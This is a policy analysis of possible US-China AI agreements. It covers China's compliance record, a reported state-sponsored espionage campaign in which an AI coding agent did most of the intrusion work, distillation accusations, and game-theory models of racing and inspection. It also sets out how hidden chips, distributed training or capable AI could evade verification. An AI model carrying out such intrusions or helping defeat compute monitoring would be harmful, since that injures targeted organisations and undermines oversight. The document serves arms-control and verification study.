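China stopped nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024, after one round in November 2023. This did not break any agreement. China's Foreign Ministry said that American arms sales to Taiwan had ruined the political atmosphere and that the United States was entirely responsible. American officials replied that talks about avoiding nuclear war should not depend on other disputes.

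The episode supports the view that cooperation will be limited, because it shows that Beijing will use safety talks to protest about Taiwan, much as it has let crisis lines go unanswered. But it does not show that China refuses all restraint, since four months later Xi accepted the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons decisions even though the United States was still selling arms to Taiwan.

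China's position on autonomous weapons is less restrictive than it sounds. At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them as weapons that act entirely without human intervention and cannot be stopped once started, and added that they might learn to exceed human expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon, and the ban would still allow a drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, called the position strategic ambiguity.

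On military AI more broadly, China has signed some declarations and avoided others. It joined a general call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 but did not endorse a more detailed American declaration that year. In December 2023 it abstained when 152 countries voted at the UN to study the dangers of autonomous weapons. It did not sign the text from the Seoul summit in 2024, and neither China nor the United States signed the one from the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. China seems willing to renounce what it would not use anyway, as it did in Lima. This makes more such declarations likely but does not raise the chance of a binding limit on weapons China finds useful.

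### Espionage and distillation

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 companies and government bodies. According to Dodge and Hochberg's summary of the findings, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work itself, sometimes sending several requests a second, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic said people still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

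Beijing denies sponsoring hackers, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for others to check who was responsible. If Anthropic was right, the campaign is hard to reconcile with Chinese calls to prevent the misuse of AI. It does not show that China breaks AI agreements, since none prohibited it, and governments that spy on each other have often signed treaties. But it would make a ban on AI-enabled cyberattacks harder to reach, because a state that already finds these attacks useful would have more to give up.

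China denies the accusations of distillation that three American agencies made in September 2026. The accusations also bear more on whether China can be trusted than on whether it has broken a treaty. Distilling an American company's model without permission breaks the company's terms of service, but no agreement between the two governments mentions distillation.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Some indirect evidence comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which reports that K3 was good at general tasks and much weaker at hacking. A model that had learnt from Claude might well show this pattern, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and few examples would have got through. But Moonshot could also have spent little effort on hacking before K3.1, whose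 scores rose very quickly, so the pattern does not prove distillation.

The agencies' claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying matters more here than the copying itself. If that is true, officials tolerated something they knew Washington regarded as theft while preparing for safety talks. This would support the view that Beijing puts rivalry first. It barely weakens the case for exchanging safety tests, because the tests would give Chinese companies nothing worth distilling.

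### Agreements China has kept

Dodge and Hochberg claim that China would sign an AI treaty intending to cheat, and they base this partly on China's record in trade. That record is mixed, and China's record in some other fields is fairly good.

| Commitment | What China did | What critics say |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared its sites and admitted inspectors hundreds of times | Washington suspects research on incapacitating drugs, which China denies |
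| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Ended legal production of the main gases, CFCs, ahead of schedule | Some factories made one illegally in the 2010s |
| Rulings of the World Trade Organization | Usually changed the rule it lost on, such as export quotas for rare earths | It often delays; after losing a 2012 case on card payments, it kept Mastercard waiting until 2024 |
| Trade deal with Trump, 2020 | Bought less than 60% of the American goods and services it had promised to buy | It bought none of the extra $200 billion; China's defenders blame the pandemic |

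The ozone case is the most instructive for AI. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government at first said it had found only a little illegal production, then closed factories and tightened inspections. By 2019 emissions had fallen back. Private companies had cheated, apparently without orders from Beijing, and the central government stopped them after foreigners produced measurements that it could not easily dispute.

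China has kept some of the agreements it signed. It accepted inspectors in its chemical industry and corrected a violation that others could measure. It complied less well with the cyber agreement, where violations were hard to prove. The 2020 trade deal does not fit this pattern, because China fell short even though its soybean purchases were easy to count. Being caught evidently matters less when keeping a promise is expensive and the other side has already started a trade war. On balance, this record is more encouraging than China's domestic rules on AI. It gives some support to the case for a treaty with real inspections, but almost none to the case for relying on a promise.

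### American conduct seen from Beijing

A Chinese official could make the same calculation about the United States, but would have fewer statements to discount, because the Trump administration often says that it does not want limits. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (quoted in Dodge and Hochberg). In September 2026 Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). American companies have done more than Chinese ones to test their models for dangerous abilities, but no federal law requires them to.

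The US action that most hurt American interests was the June 2026 export control order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Because it hurt an American company, it might be evidence that Washington is sincere about safety. But a Chinese official would find it as hard to interpret as an American would find Beijing's draft controls, since either measure could be meant to improve safety or to keep valuable technology from a rival.

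China's main complaint about agreements is that the United States abandons them. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Beijing's own, more recent example is from 29 September 2025, when Washington extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, during a truce in the trade war. China announced new controls of its own ten days later. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* sets out this sequence. Americans replied that China had been slow to release the rare earths it had promised. Both governments suspended their measures after Trump and Xi met in Busan.

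The United States cannot easily claim a better record on spying either. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the National Security Agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In October 2025, Beijing accused the agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

Americans worry that China would stay in an AI agreement and break it secretly, while Chinese officials have more reason to worry that the United States would comply for a few years and then leave after an election. By then China might have closed data centres or let inspectors see how its chips work, and it could not undo either quickly.

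## Whether compliance could be checked and would pay for both sides

Two governments can keep an agreement without trusting each other's motives if each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. That expectation depends on what each hopes to gain from racing and on its chances of hiding the attempt.

### When restraint pays

Suppose China and the United States each choose whether to hold back from building the most powerful AI or to race for it. The table gives one country's payoff, in invented units.

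| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 or 4 | 1 |

The result depends on what a country gets by racing alone. Say it gets 2, and call the probability that the other holds back *p*. Holding back then brings 3*p* on average, while racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is *p* + 1. Holding back is at least as good when

3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, so *p* ≥ 1/2.

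Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each country wants to hold back if it thinks the other probably will too, and races only because it fears the other is racing.

If racing alone brings 4 instead, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always 1 more than holding back. Both countries then race whatever they expect of each other, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. Trust doesn't help in this game, a prisoner's dilemma, because a country certain its rival would hold back would still gain by cheating.

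Inspection can help. Suppose the rival catches a secret race with probability *d* and responds by racing too, which cuts the cheat's payoff to 1. Cheating then brings

*d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 4 = 4 − 3*d*,

which is no better than 3 when *d* is at least 1/3. Inspectors who missed two cheats in three could still make cheating unprofitable. Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime", but an agreement may need less of it than they suppose.

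The more a side would gain from cheating undetected, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter cheating. If a secret victory were worth 10, inspectors would have to catch at least seven in nine violations, compared with one in eleven if it were worth only 3.2.

The more a leader fears losing control of AI, the less he gains by racing alone. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if a country can control what it builds and nothing if it can't. A leader who puts the chance of losing control at one in four would value racing alone at 3, the same as mutual restraint. At one in two, he would value it at 2, less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. So if Xi really fears losing control of AI, he has less reason to cheat, whatever he thinks of the United States.

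### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They borrow their assumptions from people who want the United States to race. These are that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should be afraid of the race, but they don't defend the assumptions themselves.

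A country that thought it was losing the AI race might attack the leader's data centres while it still could. A sudden military advantage would also require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the winner kept control of its AI, the few people in charge of a system stronger than any army could overthrow their own government.

In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These figures assume the reading of their table that fits their text. Each country should then hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will, since 10*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*) when *p* ≥ 1/9. They conclude that even very imperfect verification could be enough. They also think a public promise alone would be too weak, because the embarrassment of breaking it matters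 little when a country's survival is at stake. On that view, Washington could not rely on a speech by Xi alone, even a sincere one.

One objection is that leaders may believe they can control what they build. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is 90% sure that it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster, compared with 20% for holding back, so a government that cared only about survival would build.

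By the same arithmetic, an agreement would work if inspections convinced the US government that the chance of a secret Chinese project was below 10%. But a president who was 99% sure of keeping control would want that chance below 1%, which no inspectors could promise.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, and Xi talks mostly about its benefits. For now, they probably see a race more as a prisoner's dilemma than as a trust dilemma, so an agreement to limit AI would have to rely on detecting cheating.

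### Catching a cheat in time

Detection is useful only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development during which a country six months behind might secretly continue. He values a mutual pause at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2, a mutual race at 1.0 and waiting while the other side races at 0.6. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%, close to the one in three above.

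The leader has to detect cheating before the follower catches up, and it has less time to do so the longer the pause lasts. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can move faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors would have to work increasingly hard to catch cheating in time, and after about 19 months the inspections would cost more than the agreement was worth to either side.

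If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign. The AI Futures Project wants a five-year pause. Gan chose his numbers for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the mechanism he describes would apply to any pause that let both sides keep adding chips. MIRI's draft agreement would allow the two governments to limit chip production, which would slow that process.

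With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. Cheating would not be worth the risk, but those odds would hardly reassure a government that thought one successful violation by the other side could end its independence. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, over three times what either country would pay for in his example.

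The threat to respond to cheating also has to be believable. Gan shows that a country will respond by racing only if the power it would recover is worth the extra risk of catastrophe. A government terrified of superintelligence would have little reason to cheat, but its rival might doubt that it would ever resume development. MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem because its members would respond with sanctions or force.

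### How inspectors could check

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable way to detect the harm an AI system might do before it happens. Most proposals therefore focus on chips and how people use them.

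Inspectors would start tracking chips at the factory. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced AI processors, three companies make the special memory those processors need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that with so few suppliers, inspectors could follow every new chip to a declared data centre. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI.) But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

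Inspectors would monitor the data centre with cameras and measure its electricity use and network traffic. With current methods, chips have to exchange much more data to train a model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, so a company could keep running its chatbot but not train a successor.

A company that wanted to train a model would declare its code, data and the amount of computing it would use. Inspectors could later rerun parts of the work and see whether the results matched. Each government would look for undeclared sites using satellites, electricity records and spies, and would encourage people who knew of violations to report them.

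| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | New chips that disappear before reaching a declared site | Chips that companies sold before tracking began, and chips from secret factories | Some checks could start within about a year |
| Monitoring data centres | Large training runs at declared sites | Undeclared sites, and much of what people do with finished models | Inspectors and cameras could start now; secure monitors on the chips are probably years away |
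| Checking declared training runs | False reports about a run | Runs that nobody declared | Researchers have designed methods, but no treaty has used them |
| Intelligence | Large hidden sites | Small sites | Both governments already have satellites and spies |
| Whistleblowers | Secret research and small projects | Teams whose members are loyal or afraid | Would need new guarantees of protection and asylum |

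The estimate of about a year comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which studied ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. The paper deals mainly with American export controls but says the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. More ambitious tools are less advanced. In 2025 Scher and colleagues expected on-chip monitors that could withstand a competent state to take two to five years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such controls feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

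Monitoring could also reveal secrets, which is why Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Katzke and Futerman accept this objection for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They think a country could train its largest models in different data centres from the ones its military uses, so that inspectors would visit only the training centres. That seems workable for military secrets, but it would give less protection to companies like OpenAI, since their most valuable secrets are in the largest training runs.

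### Hidden data centres

Finding chips that a country has hidden is the hardest part of checking compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but has matched only 15% of them to specific data centres. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

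A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about ten megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip threshold for satellite detection comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

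The table shows how quickly training on hidden chips could exceed two proposed limits, using MIRI's assumptions about chip speed. MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ operations. Andrea Miotti and his co-authors have proposed 10²⁷, a thousand times as many.

| Hidden chips (H100 or equivalent) | Could outsiders find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very probably, though not certainly if the owner conceals them | 3 hours | 4 months |
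| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner conceals them | 1 day | 3 years |
| 1,000 | With difficulty | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Almost certainly not from outside | 4 months | More than 300 years |

Inspectors could not enforce MIRI's limit by searching for secret data centres, because a site too small to find could exceed it in less than two weeks. They would have to account for nearly all the chips beforehand, which is why MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips. The higher limit would be much easier to enforce, since a country would have to hide tens of thousands of chips for months or years to exceed it, but it would let companies train models far more powerful than MIRI considers safe.

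### What would weaken the checks

Better algorithms would make the higher limit harder to police as well. If the computing power needed for an equally good model keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then in five years 10,000 hidden chips could do in about five days what would take them three years now. Sudden advances are a bigger danger, because inspectors would get no warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing power needed sevenfold.

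MIRI would restrict research to prevent such advances, but restrictions on research are harder to verify than limits on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. They admit that a small team with ordinary computers could escape notice.

Companies may also learn to train models on chips in many places, linked by slower connections. A violator could then spread its chips across hundreds of ordinary buildings. Under MIRI's draft, chips that work together would count as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have no large building to look for.

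Open weights also weaken the limits, because anyone can download a published model and train it further. MIRI's draft would cap this further training at 10²³ operations, but a hundred hidden chips could do that many in 12 days. Each time a company publishes a better model, a cheat has less training left to do. Chinese companies are among the leading publishers of open models, so a treaty would probably have to cover publication as well as training.

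Compliance is also hard to check because an inspector can see that a data centre is running a finished model without knowing whether the model is answering customers or designing its successor. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI could not defeat.

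### The monitoring in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft combines all of these methods. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and put it in a declared site. It would give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, update the register every 90 days, and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

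Before approving a training run, inspectors could examine the code and data on site but could not take copies. Military and intelligence sites could have lighter monitoring, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. Neither country would sign without something like this exception, though Dodge and Hochberg would no doubt call it a loophole.

If one government suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council approved, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites, which is a weakness. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A government that vetoed an inspection would at least confirm the other's suspicions.

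Each country would also run its own verification, using satellites, electronic surveillance and cyber-intelligence, and would promise not to interfere with the other's. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with both countries. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

### What China has said about inspection

In its main texts on AI, the Chinese government neither offers to accept foreign inspectors nor rules them out. The Chinese scholars Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying went a little further by signing the 2025 Shanghai statement, which called for red lines that others could verify but did not say that foreigners should enter Chinese data centres. Yao's repeatable tests would not require such visits, but they would not reveal a secret training run either. Sun Chenghao expects little from military talks, partly because verification is difficult.

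Beijing has been more explicit about verifying a ban on nuclear tests. When it signed the test ban treaty in 1996, it said it firmly opposed any abuse of verification, including the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty. During the negotiations it had also pushed to make inspections harder to approve, and under the treaty they need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council. Chinese officials who still think this way would dislike much of MIRI's draft, particularly its provisions on cyber-intelligence and asylum for Chinese whistleblowers.

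China might accept more formal inspections. It already admits inspectors to its chemical industry, and the IAEA inspects some of its civilian nuclear facilities. Cai Cuihong's insistence on equality suggests that Beijing would want the same access in return. Chinese inspectors would then visit data centres in Texas and Virginia. American companies would have more to lose because they are ahead, so Washington might be more reluctant than Beijing to admit inspectors.

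Inspectors would also have to deal with local officials in China. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments in the north under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a province proud of its AI company might obstruct foreign inspectors in similar ways, so the central government would have to want the agreement to work.

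### What each kind of agreement would need

The less a country could gain by cheating, the less its rival needs to check.

| Agreement | What a cheat would gain | What the other side would have to check | Could it do so in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared declaration | Almost nothing | Nothing | No need |
| Regular dialogue | Very little | Whether the officials turn up and know their subject | Yes |
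| Notification mechanism | Secrecy about an embarrassing failure | Whether warnings are true, and whether the other side kept quiet about an incident | Partly |
| Ban on particular uses | A military or intelligence advantage | Who carried out an attack, or how a command system works | Rarely, and usually only afterwards |
| Cap on training | Possibly a decisive lead | All large groups of chips, including hidden ones | Only a high cap, and only with inspectors in both countries |

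The two governments can therefore have an incident channel without inspectors. Test calls would show whether anyone answers, and a company or a victim might reveal an incident that a government had kept quiet about.

Bans on attacking power grids with AI or letting AI launch nuclear weapons would have to depend on neither side wanting to break them, because compliance would be hard to check. Even after an attack on a grid, the two governments would probably argue about who was responsible, as they did over the 2015 cyber-espionage promise. Checking the nuclear ban would require access to command systems that no nuclear power would open to a rival.

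A cap would be easiest to verify if it applied only to the very largest training runs and lasted a year or two. The two countries would not have to find every small cluster, and better algorithms and new chips would have less time to undermine the limit. Both countries could prepare now by registering their largest data centres and testing inspection methods on a few of them. MIRI would consider such a cap much too weak, and the cap would not stop companies from using existing models to design better ones.
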